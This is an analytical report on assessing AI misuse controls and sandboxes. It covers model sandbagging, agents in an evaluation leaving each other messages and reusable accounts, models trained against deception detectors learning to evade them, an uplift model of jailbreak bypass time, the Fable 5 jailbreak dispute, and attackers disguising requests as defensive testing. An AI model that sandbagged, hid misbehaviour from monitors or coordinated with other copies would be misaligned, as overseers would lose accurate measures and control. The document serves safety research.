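A model sandbags when it deliberately performs below its ability in a test. Sandbagging mainly distorts the second factor. If the model attacking a sandbox only pretends to try, the sandbox looks stronger than it is. A model could also hide the hacking skill that would have led its developer to choose a stronger sandbox.

Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1, but it might not have detected sandbagging if there had been any. The model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

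In late 2025 researchers tested detection methods with an auditing game. One team prepared models that sandbagged, or underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to tell them from models that were simply weaker. Neither methods that used only the models' answers nor simple methods that read their internal activity could do this consistently. Extra training on the task reliably brought the sandbagging models up to full performance, but it also improved some of the honest models, so a jump in the score didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

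A developer evaluating a sandbox needs to know the model's full ability more than whether the model is sandbagging. If training raises the score, the developer can use the higher score without determining the model's motives. This is much easier for a task with known solutions. To train a model to reveal an escape route that nobody else has found, the developer would need examples that don't exist. Training on known flaws may draw out some of the skill, but if the model still does poorly, it may lack the skill or still be hiding it.

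### Many copies of one model

A developer may run thousands of copies of a model, all with the same parameters. Copies that meet the same situation may well make the same choice, whereas outside attackers differ in skill and motive, so they rarely all act on the same day. Suppose that 1,000 copies each have a 0.1% chance of attempting something harmful this year. The expected number of attempts is one, whether the copies act independently or alike. If they act independently, there is a 63% chance of at least one attempt and almost no chance of more than ten. If they always act alike, there is a 99.9% chance of no attempts and a 0.1% chance of 1,000 attempts.

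In the second case, years of monitoring would probably find nothing. The second factor would also change, because an investigator who can handle one rogue agent may be unable to handle a thousand, and a flaw that lets one copy out of its sandbox is likely to let out every copy that tries it.

Copies can also affect each other. During AISI's incident, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. The 43 runs of Mythos 5 were therefore not 43 independent trials, and AISI says the 19 actions were not separate incidents. Isolating each agent from the outside world isn't enough if agents can leave messages or accounts for one another.

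### Training that uses the control's signal

When a control catches a model misbehaving, the developer can train the model to stop, but the model may learn to avoid detection instead. Researchers have trained models against detectors that look for signs of deception. Depending on the conditions, the models either became more honest or kept deceiving in ways the detector missed. Accurate detectors and limits on how far training could move the model from its starting point both made honesty more likely.

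Before a model is trained on a detector's alarms, a fall in alarms is fair evidence that the model is making fewer attempts at misbehavior. After that training, a fall could equally mean that the model is hiding a larger share of its attempts, and the detector's own record can't distinguish the two. A developer can keep a second detector out of training and use it only for testing, but if the two detectors look for similar signs, they may both miss what the model has learned to hide.

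The same reasoning applies to a sandbox if the developer penalises models in training whenever they touch its boundary. This may produce models that respect boundaries in general, or models that avoid only the places where they were penalised. Testing the models in a sandbox of a different design, with openings they have never encountered, would help show which has happened.

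## From bypass effort to expected harm

Suppose a red team finds that attackers need two months to bypass a control. The harm this prevents depends on how many attackers give up and how many could cause the same harm without the model. In their safety case, Clymer and colleagues use an uplift model, a set of equations that converts the time a bypass requires into the expected harm that remains.

### How added time lowers the chance of success

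The model needs these quantities:

- a, the number of attempts per year
- D, the expected damage per successful attempt
- f(t), the share of attackers who will invest time t in an attempt
- p_none(t), the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds without the AI assistant
- p_pre(t), the same chance with an assistant that has no controls
- Q, the number of harmful requests an attacker makes per day to an assistant without controls
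- E(r), the total time an attacker needs to get past the controls for r requests

Experts on the threat estimate the first four. They use tests of the assistant's dangerous capabilities to estimate p_pre and Q, and red-teaming supplies E(r), with extra time added for banned accounts. The risk with and without the assistant is then

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

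uplift = R_post − R_none

Each integral is the average chance of success across all attackers. The first equation corrects an error in the published version, where Clymer and colleagues print p_pre although their definitions require p_none. As printed, the equations would compare the protected assistant with the unprotected one, and the uplift would be negative for any control that slowed attackers.

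The remaining curve, p_post, is the chance of success when the controls are on. It comes from shifting p_pre:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose an attacker makes 10 requests a day, so that 300 requests take 30 days. If getting past the controls for all 300 takes another 60 days, an attacker who spends 90 days with the controls on has the same chance of success as one who spends 30 days with them off.

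### An example with three groups of attackers

In this invented example, half the attackers work for one month, 30% for three months and 20% for a year. Each month of work adds 1 percentage point to the chance of success with an unprotected assistant, and 0.1 points without AI. Attackers can ignore the assistant if they would do better without it.

| Time invested | Share of attackers | Success without AI | Unprotected assistant | Control that adds 2 months | Control that adds 11 months |
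|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.3% | 3% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 12 months | 20% | 1.2% | 12% | 10% | 1.2% |
| Average | | 0.38% | 3.8% | 2.35% | 0.38% |

The one-month attackers don't have enough time to get past the two-month control, so they work without AI. The three-month attackers have one useful month left, and the year-long attackers have ten. The average chance of success falls from 3.8% to 2.35%, which removes 1.45 of the 3.42 percentage points of uplift, or about 42%. If there are 50 attempts a year and each success does $100 million of damage, expected harm is $190 million a year without the control and $117.5 million with it, compared with $19 million if no attacker had AI.

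A control that takes 11 months to evade removes all the uplift. Even the most patient attackers would have only one month left to use the assistant, which would give them a 1% chance of success, less than the 1.2% they would have without the assistant. But if someone publishes a free jailbreak that anyone can use, the evasion time drops to zero and the average returns to 3.8%, whichever control the developer had installed.

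The option to ignore the assistant is an addition to the published model. Without it, the equation for p_post gives attackers who spend a year a 1% chance of success against the 11-month control and everyone else no chance. The average would be 0.2%, below the baseline, which would imply that releasing the assistant made attackers less competent. A developer can avoid this by using the higher of p_post(t) and p_none(t) for each attacker.

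Almost 90% of the uplift that remains after the two-month control comes from the fifth of attackers who spend a year. If they made up 40% of attackers and the one-month group 30%, the same control would remove only 31% of the uplift. These year-long attackers are probably the hardest to count.

A control's effect also depends on whether it delays the attacker once or on every request. An attacker has to find a universal jailbreak only once, which takes two months in the example. Suppose instead that the attacker has to find a new bypass for every request, and this doubles the time each request takes. Every attacker's chance of success is then half what it was with the unprotected assistant, and the average is 1.9%, so this control removes 56% of the uplift. It does less than the two-month control against the one-month attackers, who still have a 0.5% chance, but much more against the year-long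 attackers, whose chance falls to 6%.

### Six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list the assumptions behind their model:

1. An attacker can succeed only by spending at least two weeks, the minimum that counts as an attempt.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
3. Attempts are independent of one another.
4. The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.
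5. Attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would to an unprotected assistant, and just spend longer on them.
6. Attackers aim for a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from making more.

They admit that some of these are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing values that overstate the risk.

Correlation between attempts doesn't change the expected number of successes, so the independence assumption is a problem only where one attacker's work changes another's chances, as when somebody shares a jailbreak. The assumption about requests is more doubtful, because an attacker who has to work hard for each answer will presumably ask only the most useful questions. The control would then slow that attacker down less than the model predicts.

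The weakest assumption is the fixed number of attempts. People may make an attempt because an AI assistant makes it look feasible, and a control may then deter them. Suppose that releasing the assistant in the example doubles the number of attempts from 50 to 100 a year. Without a control, expected harm is $380 million. If everyone behind the extra attempts carries on despite the two-month control, expected harm is $235 million, and the control has removed 40% of the uplift. If the control deters all of them, expected harm is $117.5 million, and the control has removed 73% of the uplift. The red team's result is the same in both cases. A developer could assume the largest plausible number of attempts to avoid underestimating the harm, but that wouldn't show which percentage is closer to the truth.

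Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and warn that very conservative estimates could amount to "crying wolf". The model also suits only some kinds of harm. If an attacker needs just a few answers, or can do the damage within days, the developer has little time to notice and repair a failing control.

The model can also be used to compare controls with measures unrelated to the assistant, such as securing power stations against hackers. In the example, a measure that halved the damage per success would reduce expected harm from $190 million to $95 million, a larger reduction than the two-month control achieves. It would also halve the $19 million of baseline harm.

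### The Fable 5 episode

The uplift depends as much on the baseline as on the control. In June 2026, a dispute over the baseline contributed to the withdrawal of two of the most capable AI models on the market.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It had the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but its classifiers were meant to block the more dangerous hacking skills. Researchers at Amazon soon found a bypass and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials on 11 June, in a call about something else. The next day the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

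Anthropic argued that the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers already had. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

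Government officials, by contrast, said the bypass opened up the full hacking abilities of the stronger model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. An official told Axios for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they did not reach the level Mythos had set. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that it had not gone through an interagency review.

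The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic compared the outputs in the report with what attackers could get elsewhere. The officials were concerned with everything the underlying model could do, which would matter if the same method could give attackers access to it. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the reported outputs were of little use to attackers, but it doesn't show what else the method might have produced. To find out, someone would have to try the method on tasks that the weaker models fail. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and the officials have publicly given no example of one.

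Anthropic had an obvious interest in a low estimate, since the order had taken its best products off the market. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have reported jailbreaks to many developers, say companies listen but dispute how severe the findings are. The government's motives are also open to question. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes Senator Mark Warner, who normally favours stricter oversight of AI, asking whether the administration's hostility to Anthropic lay behind the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the order was partly a response to suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. If so, the order addressed a risk that no test of Fable 5's classifiers could have measured.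 An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House hadn't raised that concern in their talks about the jailbreak.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who advises the Commerce Department, believed she was the only outside expert to have read the Amazon report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used ordinary defensive requests and several manual steps, on code whose flaws were already known or had been planted. She didn't consider this a bypass. Her account supports Anthropic's, although Anthropic chose to show her the report. Dozens of other security professionals signed an open letter saying that models like Mythos were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Most of them can't have read the report, so their letter is evidence about the baseline more than about the bypass.

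*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that Anthropic itself had reported a separate jailbreak of Fable 5 by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's testers developed it for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Showing that the Amazon finding was harmless therefore didn't show that Fable 5's controls were hard to bypass.

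### Which baseline to use

The three groups of attackers show how much depends on this choice. If rival models already add 0.9 percentage points per month to an attacker's chance of success, compared with 1 point for the new assistant, the baseline is 3.42% instead of 0.38%, and the unprotected assistant adds only 0.38 points. With the two-month control, every attacker does better by switching to a rival. The control therefore removes a larger share of the uplift than it did without rivals (100% instead of 42%), but it lowers the average chance of success by less (0.38 points instead of 1.45).

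Counting rival models in the baseline is right for a decision about one model, because attackers will use them, but it can understate the risk from the industry as a whole. If two companies offer equally capable models without controls, removing either one changes nothing, so each can truthfully report an uplift of zero, even if the two models together have raised attackers' chance of success tenfold. To measure what AI adds to the risk, a regulator needs a baseline with no AI, or with none above a certain level of capability.

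The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the classifier also flags harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure.

By Anthropic's account of the baseline, the 99% represents very little prevented harm. When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests had found the same flaws. The block would prevent more harm if, as the officials believed, the technique could also have drawn out abilities that Opus lacks. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that finding and fixing flaws is defenders' daily work, and that attackers can use other models. If the false alarms delay repairs, every attacker is more likely to succeed, including those who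 never use AI. The new classifier may therefore have increased total harm, though nobody in the dispute offered an estimate.

### Grading jailbreaks by severity

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that someone had bypassed the model's restriction on cyberattacks, but not what they gained by it. The harm from a bypass is hard to judge partly because it may unblock only requests in the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that Anthropic's classifiers block on purpose. Widening the margin can increase the number of bypasses because it adds harmless requests to unblock.

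In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Output that speeds up experts scores highest. If an expert has to pick out the few useful answers from many wrong ones, the score is lower.
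- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A published one gets full marks, and one that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, can score zero.

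The total gives a provisional level, but if the capability gain is zero, the grader ignores the other axes and assigns CJS-0. Graders can raise the provisional level, for instance when the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover the flaw that month, when no other tool could find it, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If the same jailbreak led a model to the flaw today, it would rate CJS-0 even though the model did the same thing, because every scanner now detects the flaw and the capability gain would be zero.

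The axes correspond roughly to parts of the uplift model. Capability gain resembles the gap between p_pre and p_none, while ease of weaponization and discoverability affect the evasion time. Adding the scores makes sense if each point on an axis stands for the same multiple of risk, because adding points is then equivalent to multiplying risks, as with logarithms. But Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic only "in spirit", and the scale has no axis for the number of attackers. A CJS-3 jailbreak is more urgent than a CJS-1, but the levels can't be converted into numbers of deaths or financial losses.

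The developer also has considerable influence over the result, because whoever scores the capability gain decides which other tools to compare with. The rule against lowering a level doesn't prevent this, though it does prevent one kind of abuse. CNAS proposes that two US government bodies run a standing process to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess its severity. Its four axes overlap with Anthropic's but include depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a long conversation or extended work by an agent. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed another scale, modelled on the standard one for software flaws. The scale grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

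### When attackers choose their targets

All these methods treat risk as a product of separate factors. In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised this approach in counterterrorism, where the US Department of Homeland Security was using the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. Cox's main objection was that attackers choose targets partly based on vulnerability and consequence. Threat therefore depends on the other two factors and can't be estimated separately from them.

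For example, suppose 100 attackers make one attempt each, split equally between two AI models, and 10% of attempts on each model succeed, so the expected number of successes is 10. A regulator has the resources to either cut the success rate on the first model to 1% or cut the rate on both models to 6%. With threat fixed at 50 attempts per model, the formula predicts 5.5 successes under the first plan and 6 under the second, so the first plan looks better. But if attackers notice the change and all move to the second model, the first plan leaves 10 expected successes, the same as before. The second plan leaves 6, because it gives attackers no reason to move.

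Cox also pointed out that multiplying averages gives the wrong answer when factors are correlated. For example, an AI model that tries to escape only where it has found a flaw in its sandbox gets out more often than the averages suggest. Cox preferred two-level models, in which the defender predicts how attackers would respond to each possible defence and then chooses the defence with the least harm after that response.

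The formula is correct if the analyst re-estimates each factor after every change. In the example, threat to the first model falls to zero and threat to the second rises to 100 attempts, which gives the right total of 10. But re-estimating the factors requires predicting how attackers will respond, which is the hard part, and the formula doesn't help with that.

In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Barry Ezell and colleagues defended probabilistic methods, arguing that no single method was likely to be enough for terrorism. Gerald Brown and Cox answered in 2011 that experts' estimates of attack probabilities can still mislead, since attackers act on what they themselves know. Models in which attackers always respond perfectly also have problems, because real attackers may not know which target is weakest. If only half of those attacking the first model moved, the first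 plan would leave 7.75 successes, about midway between the two predictions. In adversarial risk analysis, a compromise that David Ríos Insua and colleagues proposed in 2009, the defender assigns probabilities to attackers' aims and beliefs and uses them to calculate what the attackers are likely to do.

Cox's objection applies to the uplift model too. Clymer and colleagues let attackers differ in patience, but they fix each attacker's time in advance. In the example, the three-month attackers might give up once they saw how little time the two-month control left them. The control would then remove 51% of the uplift instead of 42%. If the three-month and year-long attackers instead decided to work two months longer, the control would remove only 13%.

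### Models built from expert estimates

Several recent models try to estimate more of the factors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out a procedure in six steps:

1. Describe a scenario in which AI contributes to harm.
2. Break it into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose measurable indicators of what AI models can do, such as benchmark scores.
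5. Estimate how each factor changes as those scores rise.
6. Combine the factors into a statement such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year".

Its companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, does this for nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts made estimates in several rounds, and language models acting as experts made others. The researchers combined the estimates with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each factor from its plausible range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to show how widely the result varies.

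Such ranges are wide. Suppose each of four factors could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the product could be off by a factor of about nine, so if the estimate is $100 million a year, the true figure could be anywhere from $11 million to $900 million. If all four errors point the same way, the product could be off by a factor of 81. Comparing two controls is easier than estimating total harm, because errors in the number of attempts or the damage per success affect both controls equally and cancel out, unless one control deters more attackers than the other.

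Benchmark scores also measure what a model can do, not how hard its controls are to bypass. A developer could use these models to estimate p_pre and the baseline, but would still need a red team to measure the evasion time.

Forecasters have estimated the effect of controls directly. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With controls on the models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the median fell to 0.4%, so the experts expected these measures to remove about 90% of the increase. But they judged the measures together, and DNA screening would still work even if jailbreaking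 the models took no effort, so the 90% can't be attributed to the controls on the models alone.

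## What real attackers do when a control blocks them

In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, attackers who meet a control keep making the same requests and just take longer. Real attackers can also give up, try harder, switch to another method, or switch to another target, and the harm a control prevents depends on how many choose each.

Suppose 100 attackers use one company's model, and each has a 10% chance of doing $10 million of damage. The company then adds a control, and they respond as follows (all figures are invented):

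| Response | Attackers | Chance of success afterwards | Expected harm before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 30 | 0% | $30 million | $0 |
| Try harder | 20 | 5% | $20 million | $10 million |
| Switch to a method the control misses | 10 | 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
| Switch to another company's model | 40 | 5% | $40 million | $20 million |

Harm through the company's own model falls from $100 million to $20 million, but $20 million of harm has moved to the other model. Displacement is the share of prevented harm that reappears elsewhere:

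displacement = rise in harm elsewhere / fall in harm at the protected target

Displacement here is 20/80, or 25%, so the control prevents $60 million of harm, not $80 million. The percentage depends on what counts as elsewhere. If the company had counted only harm done by the old method, it would have recorded a fall of $90 million and displacement of 33%, but the net reduction would still be $60 million.

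Displacement can exceed 100% if attackers move to something worse. It can also be negative if they stop attacking targets the control doesn't cover, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

### Hijackers at Google's login page

Some of the best field data on blocked attackers come from Google accounts. When a sign-in looks suspicious, Google asks for extra proof of identity, called a login challenge. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, examined over 350,000 challenges that Google had shown to hijackers in early 2018. About 300,000 went to bots, which try stolen passwords in bulk, and 50,867 to phishers, who trick people into typing their passwords into fake pages. Another 453 went to attackers who had singled out particular victims. These are the shares of challenges that the hijackers failed to pass:

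| Challenge | Bots | Phishers | Targeted attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the last login location | 100% | 10% | too few cases |
| Give the recovery phone number | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Give the recovery email address | 73% | 68% | 79% |
| Enter a code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Tap "yes" on a prompt on the phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Some of these samples are small, so the margin of error is 28 percentage points for bots asked about location and at least 20 for targeted attackers asked for a phone number or email address. Even so, the location question stopped every bot in the sample but few phishers, probably because phishing pages collect the location along with the password.

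The published rates also let us estimate what hijackers did when Google asked for the recovery email address. Of the bots, 27% answered correctly, about 60% answered wrongly, 13% left and none asked for a different challenge. Of the phishers, 32% answered correctly, 14% answered wrongly, 19% asked for a different challenge and 35% left. When faced with a phone prompt, 45% of phishers asked for a different challenge. This rarely helped them, because Google doesn't offer weaker challenges when an account has a linked phone.

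Targeted attackers were persistent. Some failed attacks went through 12 challenges before the attacker stopped, and some successful ones took nine.

Hijackers also attacked other accounts to reach the one they wanted. When Google sent a code to a backup email address, phishers supplied the code 8% of the time, twice as often as when Google sent it by text message. Doerfler and colleagues infer that some phishers had already broken into the backup account, so the code protected the Google account only if the backup account was also secure.

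The study can't provide a displacement rate because Google saw hijackers leave but not where they went next. Google also didn't assign challenges to hijackers at random. Accounts with a linked phone got stronger challenges, and the owners of those accounts may have been more careful in other ways.

Google could stop more hijackers by challenging every user, but 38% of users in an experiment didn't have their phone with them when challenged (Google, 2019).

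### Attacks built to defeat a second factor

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code or a tap on a phone, as a normal part of signing in. In 2023, Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft estimated that it cut the risk of a break-in by 99.22% across business accounts and by 98.56% for accounts whose passwords had leaked.

Some attackers have switched methods to get past login checks. In a conference talk, Milka, a security engineer at Google, presented evidence that attackers had begun to collect answers to login challenges, along with the data that companies use to judge whether a sign-in is suspicious. In 2022 Microsoft described a phishing campaign against more than 10,000 organisations. The fake pages passed everything the victim typed, including the login code, to the real site, and the attackers then took over the session. That September someone got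 into Uber's systems by sending a contractor repeated approval prompts until the contractor accepted one. Microsoft reported in 2024 that phishing that relays sign-ins to the real site had risen by 146% in a year.

Security keys, small devices that check the site's address before responding, resist this kind of relay. They stopped every attack in Google's data, though the sample was small.

In the same 2024 report, Microsoft said that more than 99% of the attacks it saw on accounts still targeted passwords. Most attackers didn't need a new method while so many accounts lacked a second factor. Protecting one account didn't necessarily push the harm onto another, because a bot that tries every leaked password was already trying the unprotected accounts. Harm is more likely to shift when an attacker has limited time and has to choose between targets. But if everyone adopted a second factor,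 attackers would have much more reason to work on defeating it, and the share of attacks aimed at passwords would probably fall. An effect measured while few people use a control may therefore not last once the control is common.

### Metal detectors and other forms of terrorism

Airports in the United States introduced metal detectors in early 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988 to look for effects on other kinds of attack. They modelled the kinds of attack together, so that a change in one could affect the others. After the detectors arrived, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats decreased, while kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations increased. The University of Alabama article *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*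 describes the substitution as one for one, with the number of incidents unchanged.

The economists Enders and Sandler (2001), in *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99*, assume that a terrorist group divides its money and people between kinds of attack so that the last dollar spent on each brings the same expected gain. Metal detectors make hijacking take more resources, so the group does less of it and more of something else. The substitute can be worse. Attacks on US embassies usually injured nobody, but after the embassies improved their security, terrorists assassinated more staff away from the protected grounds. Enders and Sandler therefore favour measures that make every kind of attack harder or reduce the group's resources, such as better intelligence and freezing its funds.

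The size of the effect is uncertain. In one model, the long-run increase in fatal incidents after the detectors were introduced is 7.79 a quarter. In another, fatal incidents rise gradually from eight a quarter in late 1972 to 22 in 1976, an effect of 14 if the detectors caused the whole increase. Some of it may have come from terrorist groups forming international networks in the same years, and a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the two causes.

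CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes, summarises a meta-analysis of five studies of airport screening. On average, hijackings fell by 6.25 per period and other attacks rose by 6.8. The ratio of these figures, 109%, is not a reliable estimate of displacement, because they are averages over overlapping categories, taken from studies that mostly share authors and data. They also count all incidents equally, whether hoaxes or massacres. When all the results were combined, the average effect was a fall of about one incident, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.9 to a rise of 1.0. This is compatible with either complete displacement or a worthwhile net reduction.

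### Burglars often don't go round the corner

Ordinary crime often does not shift elsewhere when a control blocks it. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and lighting. Displacement appeared in 26% of the tests that looked for it, and diffusion of benefits, where crime also falls beyond the measure's target, appeared in 27%. In the 13 studies that could measure its size, displacement offset only part of the reduction in crime. Later reviews of policing in crime hotspots also found that nearby areas were at least as likely to benefit as to suffer.

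Many offenders don't want the crime enough to look for another opportunity when a control blocks them. In interviews by Bennett and Wright (1984), only 43% of burglars said they would look for another target if something stopped them. Moving elsewhere also means more work and less certainty, because offenders know certain streets. Those who do adapt may not commit enough crimes to replace all those prevented. After a scheme in Liverpool put gates across the alleys behind houses, more of the remaining burglars got in through the front, but total burglaries still fell substantially.

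These reviews may underestimate displacement. Most of the studies looked for it in the streets next to the protected area, so they would have missed burglars who moved across town. Only 5% of tests checked whether crime moved to another time of day or week, but 36% of those found that it had. Only 14% checked whether offenders switched to another target, and 33% of those found that they had. Researchers may have checked where they already suspected a shift, so the true rates could be lower.

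The contrast between burglars and terrorists suggests asking how badly people who misuse AI want the result, and how much effort their next-best route takes. Opening another chatbot takes a minute, whereas a burglar who moves elsewhere has to learn a new neighbourhood, so displacement could be higher for AI misuse than for burglary. But someone who was only curious may not bother to try another chatbot.

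### Why better-protected firms can report more incidents

Raw comparisons of protected and unprotected targets in the field can make a control appear to increase risk when it actually reduces it. *SoK* (Woods and Böhme, 2021), a review of research on measuring cyber risk, describes studies in which firms that spent more on security, or applied more software updates, were broken into more often.

An organization with better security can suffer more break-ins even when that security works. Suppose a bank faces 50 attacks a year and its controls let 1% succeed, while a small shop with weak controls faces two and lets 10% succeed. The bank averages 0.5 successful attacks a year and the shop 0.2. With the shop's controls, the bank would average five, so its own controls reduce break-ins, even though a naive comparison with the shop suggests that they make break-ins two and a half times as common.

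The difference comes from exposure and threat. Exposure is how much a firm has that outsiders could attack, such as computers and customer accounts. Threat is how many people are trying to attack it and how skilled they are. Both affect the number of break-ins and lead firms to buy more security, so they are confounders, which distort the comparison unless the researcher allows for them. Break-ins can also lead to security spending, since many firms invest only after one. Firms with better monitoring also notice more incidents.

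Nobody can observe security, exposure or threat directly, so Woods and Böhme treat them as latent factors, which a researcher infers from several imperfect indicators. Indicators of security might include how quickly a firm applies updates and how it configures its servers. In studies that compare firms with similar exposure and threat, security still predicts break-ins, especially when the studies use several indicators of security.

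Even with these adjustments, firms may differ in ways that nobody measured. Economists who surveyed Israeli firms tried to address this with an instrumental variable, which is something that affects the chance of a breach only by changing whether firms adopt controls. They used the firms' answers about a cybersecurity directive as the instrument, and found that adopting more controls reduced the likelihood of a breach. This result depends on the assumption that the directive affected breaches only through the adoption of controls, which can't be proved from the data.

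Counting attacks separately from losses also helps. *The drivers of cyber risk*, which used data on more than 100,000 incidents, found that financial firms suffered more attacks than other sectors but had lower average costs. It attributes the lower costs to their greater spending on security.

The same distortions affect data on AI misuse. The most capable models attract the most skilled attackers, and their developers often have the strongest controls and the best monitoring. A developer that reports more misuse than its rivals may have weaker controls, a more useful model, or more people looking for misuse.

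### What people who misuse AI have been seen to do

In developers' reports on the accounts they ban, some blocked attackers try again, some give up and some change their method. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) describes government-backed hackers who mostly rephrased a refused request, sent it again, or pasted in a publicly known jailbreak, without success. One user asked Gemini for a tool to overwhelm websites with traffic, got a refusal and left. In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini had refused to help a hacker linked to China find weaknesses in a system, but gave useful answers after the hacker claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition.

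The same month, Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group got Claude to help by presenting the work as defensive testing for a security company and splitting it into innocent-looking steps. The attackers got into a few of the roughly 30 organisations they targeted. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that some of the groups it had banned were using other companies' models alongside ChatGPT. Such a group can respond to a ban by switching to a model it already uses.

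These reports show that each behaviour occurs, but not how common it is. A developer can describe only the misuse it noticed, and it chooses which cases to publish. The reports omit attackers who disguised their requests well enough to avoid detection, and everything attackers did on models that the developer doesn't run. When a banned user never returns, the developer can't tell whether that person gave up, opened an account under another name or downloaded a model.

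*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) uses a larger and less selective sample of 2.2 million conversations from six public datasets. These cover ordinary chatbot users as well as participants in hacking events at two DEF CON conferences. The team used software to score the toxicity of each side of a conversation. They counted a jailbreak as successful if both the user's and the model's sides scored above 0.5, and as failed if only the user's side did. This gave 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures.

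The team then compared about 104,000 of the conversations on measures of complexity, such as length, variety of vocabulary and how far a computer could compress the text. Jailbreaks were hardly more complex than normal conversations, and only three of 36 comparisons showed even a small difference. In the one dataset that covered a long enough period, users' messages became neither more toxic nor more complex over time. The model's answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, which the team attributes to an update. Creo and colleagues conclude that everyday users are "stuck" at a certain level of sophistication, and that there is no endless arms race with them.

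If that is right, most people who met the stricter model didn't try harder. But the team's method of identifying jailbreaks weakens this conclusion. It counts an angry user who provokes a rude reply as a successful jailbreaker, but probably counts someone who politely asks for help with a poison, and gets it, as normal. Attackers who adapt usually make their requests look harmless, so the most sophisticated attempts are the most likely to be in the normal group. The comparison could then show little difference in complexity even if some attackers were becoming much more skilled.

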